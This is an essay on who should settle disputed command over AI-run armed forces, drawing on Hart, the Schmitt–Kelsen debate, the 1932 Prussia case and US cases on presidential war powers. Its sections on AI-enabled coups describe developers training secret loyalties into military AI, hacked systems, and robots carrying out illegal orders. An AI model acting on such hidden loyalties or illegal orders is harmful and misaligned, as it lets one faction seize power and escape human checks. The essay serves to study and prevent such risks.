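# Which institution should settle disputed command over automated armed forces

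## What a disputed command is, and why automated forces need a written rule

A disputed command occurs when two people or bodies each claim lawful authority over a country's armed forces and give them conflicting orders. Most constitutions name a commander-in-chief, and many also say what happens if that person dies, is removed or becomes incapacitated. A dispute begins when people disagree about what those provisions mean, or about whether the events they describe have happened. Until now, human officers have settled such disputes by choosing whom to obey. Automated forces are armed forces whose weapons, logistics or command staff run mainly on AI systems, with few people able to refuse an order. They would need a rule for choosing, written before the dispute begins. The arbiter is the institution or procedure whose answer the forces accept.

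In an invented case, an automated brigade holds the roads into a capital city. It has several hundred armed ground vehicles and drones, a planning system that assigns them tasks, and about forty people, most of them mechanics. At 2:10 a.m. the president orders the brigade to close the roads around the parliament and let nobody in. Six minutes later the speaker of the parliament writes that the presidency passed to her at midnight and orders the brigade to return to barracks. Both messages carry valid digital signatures, because the defence ministry issued keys to everyone in the line of succession. Each sender tells the brigade to disregard the other.

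### Four kinds of dispute

The two messages don't show what the dispute is about, and the right way to resolve it depends on that. Suppose the president's term ran out at midnight and lawyers are still contesting the count of the last election. Then the question is who holds the office, and the evidence consists of recorded ballots, certificates and oaths. Suppose instead that everyone agrees he is president, but the cabinet has declared him incapable after a stroke and he has announced from the hospital that he is well. Then the question is whether he is fit. The evidence is medical, it may change by the hour, and the people who control it stand to gain or lose from the result.

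The dispute can also be about whether the office may give a particular order. Perhaps nobody doubts the president's title or his health, but the speaker objects that no president may use troops to shut out the legislature. The brigade can refuse that order and go on obeying the president in everything else, without picking a new commander. Something like this happened in South Korea in 2024, when various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

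The president and parliament may also have each formed a cabinet, in different cities, with separate judges and electoral commissions. The dispute is then over which of the two is the government. A rule such as "obey whomever the supreme court names" doesn't settle it, because each side can produce a ruling from a body it regards as the supreme court.

A crisis can also change from one kind of dispute to another. A self-coup, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes more power, may begin as a dispute over a single order. If the legislature responds by deposing the leader, the dispute becomes one over who holds the office, and if neither side yields, the country may have two governments within days. A rule that covers only one kind of dispute could therefore stop working partway through the crisis it was written for.

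### From a shared practice to a fixed rule

If a brigade of four thousand soldiers received the two messages, the colonel would call division headquarters, a legal officer would look up the succession law, and company commanders would ask each other what they planned to do. Some units would follow one message, some would follow the other, and many would wait. The eventual outcome would depend on many people's decisions, based partly on their views about the law and partly on their guesses about which side other officers would back, which is the decisive factor according to one prominent theory of coups.

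The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of the practice on which such officers draw. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that a legal system rests on a rule of recognition, the shared practice by which officials identify valid law. A regulation is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because the constitution authorises it, but the chain has to stop somewhere. For Hart, it stops at how officials behave. They treat certain sources as authoritative and criticise colleagues who do not. A written constitution does not replace this practice, since it is the constitution only because officials treat it as such.

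Hart thought the rule of recognition could be unclear. He held that when courts settle an unforeseen question about the legal system's foundations, their authority to do so may come from people accepting the ruling afterwards. The practice can also break down if officials divide over the ultimate tests of legal validity, because they have no higher rule to appeal to. A country with two governments is in roughly that position.

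Whoever builds an automated brigade has to replace this practice with something. The simplest substitute is a cryptographic key. The forces obey any order signed with it, so command depends on who holds the key, not who holds the office. A president who loses an election stays in command until somebody revokes the key, and whoever can revoke it decides who commands, whatever the constitution provides.

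Explicit code can direct the forces to obey the person whom a named body certifies, and outsiders can read the code and argue about it beforehand. But it will probably do badly in situations its programmers didn't cover. An AI model trained to weigh competing claims is more flexible, but nobody can read its rule by inspecting it. Testers can only try it on examples and hope that the examples resemble the crisis. An encoded arbiter is one that builders program or train automated forces to obey.

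Each of these methods fixes the answer before the dispute arises. A few designers and officials choose it, whereas thousands of officers did so before, and units that run the same system will tend to give the same answer at the same time. This makes the force less likely to split and fight itself, but it also removes the hours of hesitation in which people notice that an answer is bad. Hart's rule lapses once officials stop following it, whereas an encoded rule keeps operating, even when nobody believes in it any longer, until someone with access to the software changes it.

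Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI-enabled coups, argued in *46*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, that builders cannot leave the point open, because automating a military builds in some answer to constitutional crises whether or not anyone intends it. If California tried to secede, illegally but with wide support across the country, an automated army would respond in some way, even if only by doing nothing. Davidson gives the example of a force in which a tenth of the systems secretly obey a plotter and the rest default to inaction in a crisis, which lets the plotter win. In the invented case, a brigade that freezes leaves the roads to whichever claimant already has vehicles on them.

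Filan fairly objected that forces can follow the law too closely. The United States, for example, began with an illegal act of secession. The law is also less clear than people suppose. Filan claimed to be only 90 per cent sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution provides for an army and a navy. Davidson largely agreed, but replied that the present method is a power struggle that depends heavily on chance, and that a considered rule might improve on it. The objection seems to count more against a rigid rule than against having any rule.

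### What replacing soldiers removes

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to carry out a coup, and they can refuse. Mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Machines that fully replaced soldiers would remove that dependence, and one person could in principle seize power without persuading anybody. The whole army would not have to be automated, because historically a few battalions have been enough where the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

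Forethought gives several reasons why people might build armed forces that obey one person. A head of state is often the formal head of the military and so can demand obedience on respectable grounds. Correct behaviour in ambiguous situations is hard to specify, and people may not trust machines to refuse orders on their own judgment. A threat of war also shortens testing. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robots that developers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Nobody in the scenario was planning a coup when the robots were bought, but the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

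This flawed command structure is one of four routes to a military coup that the study describes. The others are secret loyalties that a developer trains into the systems, hacking, and the rapid, hidden construction of a private force. A rule about arbiters mainly addresses the flawed command structure. It would not stop a developer who has secretly trained the robots to ignore it, and it helps against hackers only so far as it makes forged orders harder to pass off.

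Forethought's remedies include requiring AI systems to follow the law and preventing any individual from controlling enough of them to stage a coup. Orders would pass through many officers, or need approval from several, perhaps with a judicial veto. But Forethought admits that it is not clear how AI systems should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims, and warns that deferring entirely to a committee is also dangerous. This uncertainty is a problem for law-following AI, the proposal for AI agents that refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. A law-following brigade would obey the lawful commander, but in the invented case both senders claim to be the lawful commander.

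The argument rests on scenarios and on the history of ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. It also assumes AI well beyond what existed when the argument was published. Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was perhaps 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". The premise about soldiers has better support than any such figure, since the South Korean refusals are a recent example of soldiers acting as a check.

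### How far military automation had come by late 2026

No country is known to have a brigade like the one in the example. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that drones flew about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, yet that a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone still took three to six people. Its judgment is that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself. Russia had come closest with a drone called the V2U. (Elsewhere the same paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so the line is evidently not a sharp one.)

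Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown quickly. InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives Ukrainian defence ministry figures of just over 7,500 robot missions in January and more than 14,000 in May, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The number of units using the robots rose from 117 to 230. The Third Army Corps planned to replace about a third of its front-line soldiers with robots by the end of the year. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the monthly total had passed 25,000 by August, though that count includes some combat tasks.

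Some attacks already take place without infantry. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, described how three aerial drones and two ground vehicles, all controlled by human operators, killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that Ukraine sent the robots in November and that Russian drones defeated them.

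When command is disputed, the software that directs weapons may matter more than the weapons themselves. Ukraine's Delta system links sensors, drones and units in one network, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made a comparable American product, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme. CSIS argues that lethal decisions increasingly take place in this kind of software, which assigns targets and tasks, and expects that it will soon select and engage targets without a human operator. Forethought cites reports that the US military also used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, in its raid to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran. It notes that no specific regulation covers general-purpose systems in the military.

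The United States is also building an institution for such forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities already available if Congress does not act. The executive branch could then shape at least the early arrangements by itself.

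American policy on military AI addresses human control at length but gives little guidance on which human should have it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" exercising authority for a lawful objective. That definition works as long as everyone agrees on who properly designated whom, but the memorandum names nobody to settle a disagreement. The Pentagon's standing directive on autonomous weapons, in the U.S. Department of War's summary, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Senate committee's draft defence bill would put similar wording into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Either claimant in the invented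 case could satisfy this requirement, because both are human.

Academic work can have the same gap. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) sets out a layered design in which the state, rather than the company that supplies the model, keeps control over versions, constraints and final approval of any action. This design is a sensible answer to a real problem with suppliers, but it treats the state as a single actor and leaves open who decides on its behalf.

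Much of the question therefore still concerns future systems. Armies have many remotely controlled machines and command software that many units share, but they don't yet have brigades that fight without operators or AI systems they trust to refuse an order. If a disputed command arose tomorrow, it would still reach people who could stop operating the machines. The case for settling the rule early is that governments are already writing the directives, contracts and training documents for later systems, and that agreeing on a rule will be much harder once there are two claimants.

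### The candidates and four tests

There are serious arguments for seven possible arbiters: the sitting executive, the courts, the legislature, a line of succession fixed beforehand, the armed forces themselves, foreign governments by recognizing one claimant, and the AI's own reading of the law. Four tests help compare them.

The first question is whether the candidate institution can answer in time. The brigade outside the parliament needs an answer within minutes, while a dispute over an election may leave weeks, and a correct ruling is of little use once one claimant has arrested the other. The second is whether someone can capture the institution, which means gaining control of it by appointment, threat, bribery, purge or forged messages so that it rules as they wish. People have more reason to capture an arbiter that automated forces obey without question than one that officers can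 ignore.

People also have to accept the arbiter's choice. Police, civil servants, taxpayers and allied governments will still be human, and if they reject the choice, the winner can govern only by turning the automated forces on them. Finally, the arbiter has to keep functioning under attack. Protecting it from capture is not enough, because an attacker who cannot control a court may silence it instead by killing the judges or cutting their communications.

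An institution will find it hard to do well on all four. A single official with a key can answer in seconds, but a gunman can control that official. Nine judges are harder to coerce but slower, and a single missile can kill them all if they sit in one building. Moving them to separate cities protects against that but makes the court depend on communication links, which a competent plotter would cut first.

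## Schmitt and Kelsen on who should guard the constitution

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, two jurists argued over who should make the final decision in disputes about the constitution. Carl Schmitt, one of Germany's leading constitutional lawyers, favored the president, while Hans Kelsen, who had helped to draft Austria's 1920 constitution and then sat on that country's constitutional court, favored a court. Both called whoever held this power the "guardian of the constitution". In 1932 they took opposite views of a case in which two sets of ministers each claimed to be the government of Prussia.

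### Schmitt's argument from the exception

Schmitt (1922) opened *Political Theology* with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean an emergency that existing law did not foresee and cannot regulate, such as a danger to the existence of the state. A riot that the police can handle under ordinary emergency rules would not count.

Schmitt began by arguing that a legal rule is general and every case is particular, so somebody has to judge whether a given case falls under the rule. The rule can lay down how to decide, but in his view its content doesn't determine who should decide. He borrowed an illustration from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. The saddler's craft serves the rider's, but that doesn't mean every saddler must obey every rider. In the same way, nobody can work out whom to obey from a ranking of laws. Unless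 someone has authority to apply the rule, Schmitt wrote, "anybody can refer to the correctness of the content". In the invented case, for example, the president and the speaker could both quote the same succession law.

People write rules for normal conditions, and they cannot list in advance every threat to the state or every measure that might be needed to save it. So a rule alone can't determine whether an emergency is real. Schmitt concluded that a constitution can at most indicate who may act in an emergency. If no one can check that person, that person is the sovereign and decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. In the foreword to the English edition, Tracy Strong points out that the German phrase covers both decisions and argues that Schmitt meant it to, since he thought neither made sense without the other.

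Schmitt added that a legal decision binds people even when it is wrong, which ends the argument for practical purposes. He thought that something in every such decision comes from the person who makes it and cannot be traced back to the rule, so his point was about more than people's liking for predictability. This view, that legal order ultimately rests on someone's decision and not on a rule, is usually called decisionism.

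### Article 48 and the choice of the president

None of this shows that a president should decide. Schmitt based that claim on the German constitution and on his low opinion of the alternatives.

Article 48 of the constitution allowed the president to compel one of the German states, by armed force if necessary, to meet its obligations to the Reich, the federal state. He could also take whatever measures were needed to restore order when public security was seriously threatened. He had to inform the Reichstag, the federal parliament, of any measures at once and lift them if it asked. Schmitt thought that this control affected only the conditions for using the power, and that the power itself had no limit. George Schwab, his translator, notes that Schmitt did accept one restriction in an earlier book on dictatorship, where he held that the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish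 it.

In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt explained why he trusted neither courts nor parliaments with this role. According to Lars Vinx, in a volume of translations with the same title, Schmitt argued that constitutional provisions are often so vague that reasonable people disagree about what they require. Judges who ruled on them would therefore be making political choices and would in effect be legislators. Schmitt thought that giving judges the job would damage the courts' standing without taking the politics out of constitutional conflict.

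Parliament had once looked like a safer guardian. *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* describes the older ideal of an assembly whose independent members passed general laws after careful discussion, so that citizens needed no further protection. Schmitt thought that ideal was obsolete because parties now ran the state for the benefit of their own supporters, and nobody in parliament spoke for the people as a whole.

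That left the president. Schmitt adapted the French liberal Benjamin Constant's idea of a neutral power standing apart from the other branches of government. In his review of the book, *Carl Schmitt, The Guardian of the Constitution*, the Marxist philosopher Karl Korsch (1932) wrote that Schmitt wanted to develop the presidency into such a power because the whole German people elected the president. Korsch thought the book was strongest in attacking the liberal belief in a neutral state. One could also attack the idea of a neutral president, because the president appointed chancellors, signed their decrees, and had won office by beating other candidates.

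### Kelsen's reply

Kelsen had argued for a constitutional court before Schmitt's book appeared. In his 1929 paper *On the Nature and Development of Constitutional Adjudication*, he described the constitution, statutes, decrees, administrative acts, court judgments and enforcement as successive steps in one process of making law. At each step, an official applies a higher rule and makes a choice that the rule leaves open. A parliament applies the constitution when it passes a statute, and a judge applies the statute when she decides a case. The parliament has much more room for choice, but in Vinx's account of Kelsen the difference is "only one of degree".

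Schmitt objected that constitutional judges make choices that the text does not settle. Kelsen could agree and reply that all other judges do the same, as does a president who decides that public security is under threat. If discretion disqualified the court, it would disqualify the president as well. Kelsen also argued that parliaments and governments apply law, so someone should check whether they have kept to it, just as a higher authority checks junior officials. Without a court that can annul their unlawful acts, he thought, the constitution lacks full legal force. He thought such a court mattered most for minorities, who need protection from the majority, and in federations, where the centre and the states need an impartial referee.

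Kelsen answered Schmitt's book in a 1931 review, *Who Ought to be the Guardian of the Constitution?* His central objection was that a president would be settling disputes to which he was a party. Kelsen argued that a constitution exists to limit those who hold power, so the worst guardian is someone to whom it gives power. De Brito, in *Schmitt's Spectre and Kelsen's Promise*, quotes Kelsen's remark that few principles command as much agreement as "no one should be judge in his own cause".

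Kelsen's guardian is a body that follows a set procedure. In the Austrian model, a federal or regional government had to bring the case, and the court's main power was to strike down the acts of other bodies. Such a court has no troops or police of its own, so it is poorly suited to seizing the state and relies on others to carry out its rulings.

The principle about judging one's own cause can apply to courts too. In 1925 the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil and criminal court, ruled that German judges could refuse to apply statutes they thought unconstitutional, and nothing stopped it from deciding the extent of its own power. Maier (2023), in *Legal Counter Revolution*, argues that the same court treated property as an inalienable right, although the constitution had given the legislature wide power over property. In her account, this suited the judges' aim of controlling legislation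 and helped conservative politicians. Kelsen's own career showed that politicians who disliked a court could also change its membership by legal means. He lost his seat on the Austrian court in the wake of a constitutional reform in 1929.

### Prussia against the Reich

A coalition under the social democrat Otto Braun governed Prussia, by far the largest German state. On 20 July 1932 the federal chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree under Article 48 to replace Braun's government with federal commissioners. President Paul von Hindenburg had drawn up the decree a few days earlier. It cited the need to restore order after deadly street fighting in the town of Altona and accused Prussia, without explanation, of breaching its duties to the Reich. Vinx holds Papen's government equally responsible for the disorder because it had recently lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary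 force. He judges that the real aim was to take Prussia away from the social democrats.

The parliamentary check in Article 48 was by then very weak. The Reichstag had been unable to form a governing majority since 1930, chancellors had been ruling by presidential decree, and Papen's government had just dissolved parliament and called elections. Braun's position was hardly better. His coalition had lost its majority in the April election. Shortly before the vote, it had changed the rules to require an absolute majority for a new prime minister. No candidate could get one afterward, so Braun stayed on as a caretaker. A Prussian official who wanted to obey the rightful government could have found a defect in either government's claim to authority.

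Braun's ministers went to the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal in Leipzig that heard disputes between the Reich and the states, rather than resist by force. Several other states supported them, fearing they might be next.

Schmitt, appearing for the federal government, told the court that the case depended on "who represents the Land of Prussia" (a *Land* is a German state). If the president had lawfully appointed the commissioners, they were the government of Prussia. The ousted ministers could no longer speak for it, and could appear in court only through a procedural fiction. Schmitt argued in *Prussia contra Reich* (1932) that when people have put a fox in charge of the henhouse, nobody trying to remove it should have to listen to appeals to the henhouse's independence. He agreed that the court was a guardian of the constitution, but only a judicial one. In his view, the president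 was its political guardian and could decide, within limits, whether to install commissioners.

This argument would help anyone who had just deposed a rival, because it takes away ministers' right to complain as soon as they are deposed. Schmitt admitted that everything depended on whether the appointment was constitutional, but he left most of that question to the president's discretion, so the judges had little to examine.

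The court ruled on 25 October, three months after the takeover. It found that Prussia had not breached its duties, and that the Reich could not permanently remove the Prussian ministers or take over all their powers. But it held that the president could appoint a commissioner temporarily, because public order had been in danger. According to the encyclopaedia article *State Court for the German Reich*, Braun's government could go on representing Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, while the commissioner ruled inside Prussia. Two days after the ruling, the Waikato Times complained in *Upheld by the Court* (1932) that the judgment had legalised "three distinct Governments", presumably those of the Reich, the commissioner and Braun.

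The ruling changed little in practice, though some of the public took it as a defeat for Papen. Braun's cabinet resolved to work within the judgment, and the commissioners carried on as before, which is why Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* calls the ruling a de facto validation of the coup. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia and so gained control of its administration. Vinx records Joseph Goebbels's quip that Papen had purged republicans from the Prussian state so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do.

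Kelsen blamed the judges' deference for the confused ruling. They seemed to regard the decree as unconstitutional but refused to annul its effects, and he believed a proper constitutional court would have avoided this. David Dyzenhaus found this answer inadequate in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1997), his study of Schmitt, Kelsen and Hermann Heller, a lawyer who spoke against the Reich at the trial. He objected that Kelsen's theory can explain why a court should have authority to rule on the decree but gives the judges little guidance on how to rule. Schmitt, by contrast, thought the judges should not have examined the substance of the decree at all. He and another jurist, Ernst Rudolf Huber, argued that trials are unsuited to settling struggles for power.

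Both readings cover enforcement only briefly. The constitution made the president responsible for carrying out the tribunal's judgments. If the judges had ordered the commissioners out, Hindenburg would have had to enforce the order against his own decree, and nobody can know whether he would have. This is awkward for Kelsen, because his guardian depended on its opponent to enforce its rulings. But the case is worse for Schmitt, because his preferred guardian acted fast, got his way, and removed from power the main supporters of the constitution he was supposed to guard.

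### Schmitt and the Nazi party

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933 and by November was president of its association of jurists. He published works supporting the regime, some of them antisemitic, and remained a party member and a professor in Berlin until 1945. The Allies detained him after the war but never charged him. The contents list of *Gesammelte Schriften 1933–1936*, a collection of his writings from the period, includes a retrospective essay whose title goes from 20 July 1932, through Papen and his successor Kurt von Schleicher, to Adolf Hitler.

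Schmitt's position before 1933 is harder to describe. Schwab stresses in his introduction to *Political Theology* that in 1932 Schmitt wanted to deny extremist parties an equal chance at power, because they would use that power to shut out everyone else, and that he looked to Hindenburg to save the state. On this account, Schmitt was trying to keep the Nazis out until they came to power. But he was also counsel for a government that was seeking their support.

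Schmitt's politics don't refute the claim that rules need someone to apply them. Kelsen, a democrat, built much of his own theory on the discretion officials have when they apply rules. But Schmitt's politics do bear on his choice of the president as guardian, because he predicted that one man above the parties would protect the constitution, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler. His politics may also be more closely connected to his theory. If authority belongs to whoever manages to decide, it is hard to see on what legal ground a decisionist could reject a dictator who has decided successfully. Strong defends Schmitt against the crudest version of this charge, since Schmitt wrote of "genuine" decisions and never held that any decision is better than none. But the word "genuine" gives an officer little help in telling which decisions count.

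Schmitt had qualified his decisionist theory by November 1933. In the preface to the second edition of *Political Theology*, which he signed that month, he warned that a decisionist who concentrates on the moment may miss what is stable in political life. He also added a third kind of legal thinking, based on institutions, to the two he had described in 1922. Schwab takes this as proof that Schmitt had seen the limits of decisionism.

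### Whether "someone must decide" means one person must

Schmitt's argument from the exception supports only the premise that every dispute has to end in somebody's decision. It does not support the much stronger conclusion that one person must decide every dispute. Every football match needs a referee, but the same referee needn't take charge of every match.

Schmitt had an answer of sorts in the work of Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty. Bodin held that a prince who had to consult the estates in an emergency would not be sovereign, and that rule would pass back and forth between him and them. In modern terms, if courts settle some disputes and parliaments settle others, there must be a final way to decide which of them a case belongs to. An order of precedence, a majority vote among several bodies, or drawing lots could decide this without giving one person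 the last word. Kelsen's court already works roughly like this, because a panel of judges decides by vote.

Schmitt's theory can't settle a disputed command when two people claim to be president. "The president decides" is itself a rule, and by Schmitt's own argument a rule can't apply itself. This one works when everyone knows who the president is and the dispute is over his powers, as in 1932, when neither side doubted that Hindenburg held the office. A defender of Schmitt might reply that procedures break down in the worst emergencies, when the judges are dead or evenly split, and that some individual will then act. That is no doubt true, but presidents also die, and the rule doesn't determine which rival claimant then holds the office.

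Strong's reading suggests Schmitt might have responded that no rule can fix in advance who the sovereign is, and that people find out when somebody decides and others obey. That may well describe how many crises have ended. But it doesn't help a colonel with two contradictory messages, or the programmer who has to write the rule five years earlier, because it identifies the commander only after one of the rivals has won.

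Legislators can limit a president's emergency powers even though no one can foresee every emergency. They can set a date on which the powers expire, let another body cancel them, or forbid the president to dismiss the judges. Schmitt allowed that such limits would make the question of sovereignty less important, but he denied that they would remove it. Later constitutions have tried many such limits, with mixed results.

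A smaller but still useful part of decisionism remains. A rule for command has to identify who will apply it, and that person's or body's answer has to bind the forces even if it is mistaken, or the dispute continues. Kelsen could accept both points. Instructions to "obey the lawful commander" or respect the "properly designated" chain of command fail the first. Schmitt and Kelsen disagree over whether the decider can be a body that follows a procedure and commands nothing itself. Kelsen seems to have the stronger argument for disputes that can wait some weeks. Prussia is poor evidence for disputes that can't, because the kind of court he favored did not exist there and the court that did exist took three months.

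### When machines carry out the decision

Neither jurist wrote about forces without soldiers, so applying their arguments to automated forces requires inference. Both assumed that decisions would take effect through people. Schmitt wrote that a legal idea needs an organisation to put it into practice. The New Rambler's *Guarding the Guardians*, a review of Vinx's volume, makes the same point about constitutions, which achieve nothing without the efforts of "actual human beings". Papen's decree worked on 20 July partly because Braun's ministers chose to go to court rather than call on the Prussian police.

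Schmitt's first step, that no rule applies itself, also holds for an automated brigade. Its software checks a certificate and moves the vehicles automatically, but engineers and officials decided what would count as a valid certificate years before the crisis, without knowing its facts. Some of them may not have realised that they were settling a constitutional question. For example, an engineer who sets a time limit for resolving conflicting orders might think of it as a maintenance setting.

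Davidson's point that a force which does nothing still favours somebody also applies to software that returns "no answer" when command claims conflict. In the invented case, who gains depends on what the vehicles do in the meantime:

| What the brigade does when claims conflict | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Carries on with the order it received first | The president, whose message arrived six minutes earlier |
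| Returns to barracks | The speaker, who asked for exactly that |
| Stops where it is and lets anyone pass | Whichever side has other forces nearby |
| Stops where it is and blocks the road | The president, because members cannot reach the parliament |

People can also exploit each default. If the first order stands, a plotter gains by sending his early. If any conflict suspends all orders, anyone with a valid key can paralyse the brigade by sending a contradictory order, and a foreign enemy who stole one key could do the same in wartime.

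The Leipzig judges had already produced a similar effect with an ordinary court ruling. They cautiously left the Reich's temporary control of Prussia in place, so Papen's commissioners continued to run the state. Human officials could at least have reconsidered in November or December, as the consequences became clearer. With an automated brigade, only someone with access to the software could change course, and in a coup that person may be the one who benefits.

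Schmitt's point applies even more strongly to an automated force, because it cannot abstain. But this does little to support his preference for a single person who judges the emergency as it happens. A committee could draft the default decision, publish it and test it against invented crises long before anyone needs it, which is closer to Kelsen's way of working. Putting one person in charge would also be riskier than it was in 1932. Schmitt held that the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it, and this limit depended on officials who would stop obeying him if he went further. If the brigade has orders to accept the president's word on whether there is an emergency and how to respond, nothing in the brigade enforces that limit.

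## The case for obeying the sitting executive

In most presidential systems the armed forces already take orders from the president, so encoding that rule would keep an arrangement officers know. The brigade outside the parliament would keep obeying the president rather than the speaker, at least until the president left office in a way nobody disputed. This is probably the easiest of the seven rules to write. It may also work best in the emergency armies mainly train for, a foreign attack while everyone agrees who is in charge.

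### One commander and no gap

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single executive in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt their constitution. He thought one person could generally act more quickly and secretly than any group. He noted that quarrels between Rome's two consuls had harmed the republic, and added that when several people share power, the public can't tell whom to blame.

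Obeying the sitting executive would still give the country a commander if an attack came during a dispute. A rule that suspends orders while someone investigates would leave it without one until the investigation ended. Obeying the incumbent also requires little of the brigade's software, which would only have to check who was on file as the executive before the dispute, not whether officials had counted the votes properly or whether the president was fit.

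The incumbent also has an electoral mandate. In *Seila Law* (2020), the US Supreme Court observed that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. Rozenshtein (2025), in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, quotes this as part of the case for presidential control of the executive branch, but calls it a poor argument. It has some force here, though, because nobody elected the generals, and the speaker may have been elected by a single district. Maurer, in *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, adds that officers who defy a president to protect the public's rights put at risk civilian control of the military, which they also swore to defend. But mandates expire, and the dispute may be about whether the incumbent's has.

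Speed is a weaker reason to obey the sitting executive than Hamilton's argument suggests. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. The US military's own AI counterattacks under authority that officials had already delegated, an officer learns of it at 3:51, and the president is told at breakfast. In an exchange that fast, the president decides no more than a court or committee would. A single commander has an advantage over them in decisions that take minutes or hours, such as whether to close the roads around a parliament.

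### Martin v. Mott

The leading American case on whether to accept a president's word began in August 1814, during the war with Britain, when the governor of New York called out militia at President James Madison's request and a private named Jacob Mott did not turn up. A court martial fined him $96. A deputy marshal named Martin seized Mott's goods to pay the fine, and Mott sued to get them back. The law allowed the president to call out the militia if there was an invasion or an imminent danger of one, and Mott objected that nobody had shown there was either.

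The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mott in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Justice Joseph Story accepted that the president could call out the militia only in certain emergencies, but held that the president alone should judge whether one had arisen and that "his decision is conclusive upon all other persons". Story reasoned that if a general could question the emergency, so could every private, and the enemy might win while they weighed the evidence. Soldiers who obeyed might later face lawsuits in which they had to prove that the danger was real. The president's evidence might also be secret, or fall short of what a court would accept as proof.

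Some of these reasons weaken when the soldiers are machines. Drones cannot be held personally liable, and an automated brigade can check for a second signature without losing discipline. The points about secret evidence and delay still apply, although the delay now comes from whoever has to supply the second signature.

Story conceded that a president might abuse the power. His remedy was "the frequency of elections" and the watchfulness of the people's representatives. But elections are no safeguard against a president who refuses to accept the result, and the legislature can't restrain one who uses troops to shut it out. Mott's case also involved no rival claimant, since everyone agreed that Madison was president.

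The Court came closer to the question of disputed command in *Luther v. Borden* (1849), after two factions had each claimed to be the government of Rhode Island. Relying on *Mott*, it held that Congress had left the president to decide whether to send help against an insurrection there. This is a respectable precedent for letting the executive settle such disputes, but President John Tyler was judging other people's claims to office, which is much easier to defend than judging his own.

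### How courts treated the president's word in 2025

Donald Trump's deployments of the National Guard, the part-time state forces that a president can take into federal service, tested how far courts still follow *Mott*. He relied on a statute that lets the president call up the Guard when there is an invasion or a rebellion, or when he cannot execute federal law with "the regular forces". California, Oregon and Illinois sued, and the administration argued that courts could not review his judgment that one of these conditions was met. According to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, no court accepted that argument.

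In the California case, the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the statute's text did not make the president the sole judge of whether its conditions were met, but it read *Mott* and later cases as requiring great deference to him. Under the resulting test, as quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the president's decision must reflect a "colorable" (roughly, plausible) "assessment of the facts and law" within a "range of honest judgment". The court found that Trump's decision met that test. A Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him under the same test in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), but the court soon set that ruling aside to rehear the case with more judges.

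The outcome was different in Illinois, where Trump called up 300 of the state's Guard members on 4 October. A district judge blocked the move, and the Seventh Circuit let the troops remain under federal control but not deploy. On 23 December, in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to lift the block. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the US military, although both sides had assumed in the lower courts that it meant civilian officers. Five justices added that the president therefore probably needed legal authority to use the military to execute the laws before he could call up the Guard under this provision. They expressly left open whether courts can review a president's factual findings. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justice Clarence Thomas, thought *Mott* suggested that courts must accept them.

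The executive's speed can also protect the other branches. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority but worried about its reasoning, imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular troops too far away. He thought that under the majority's reading, the president presumably could not use this statute to send the Guard to save the judges.

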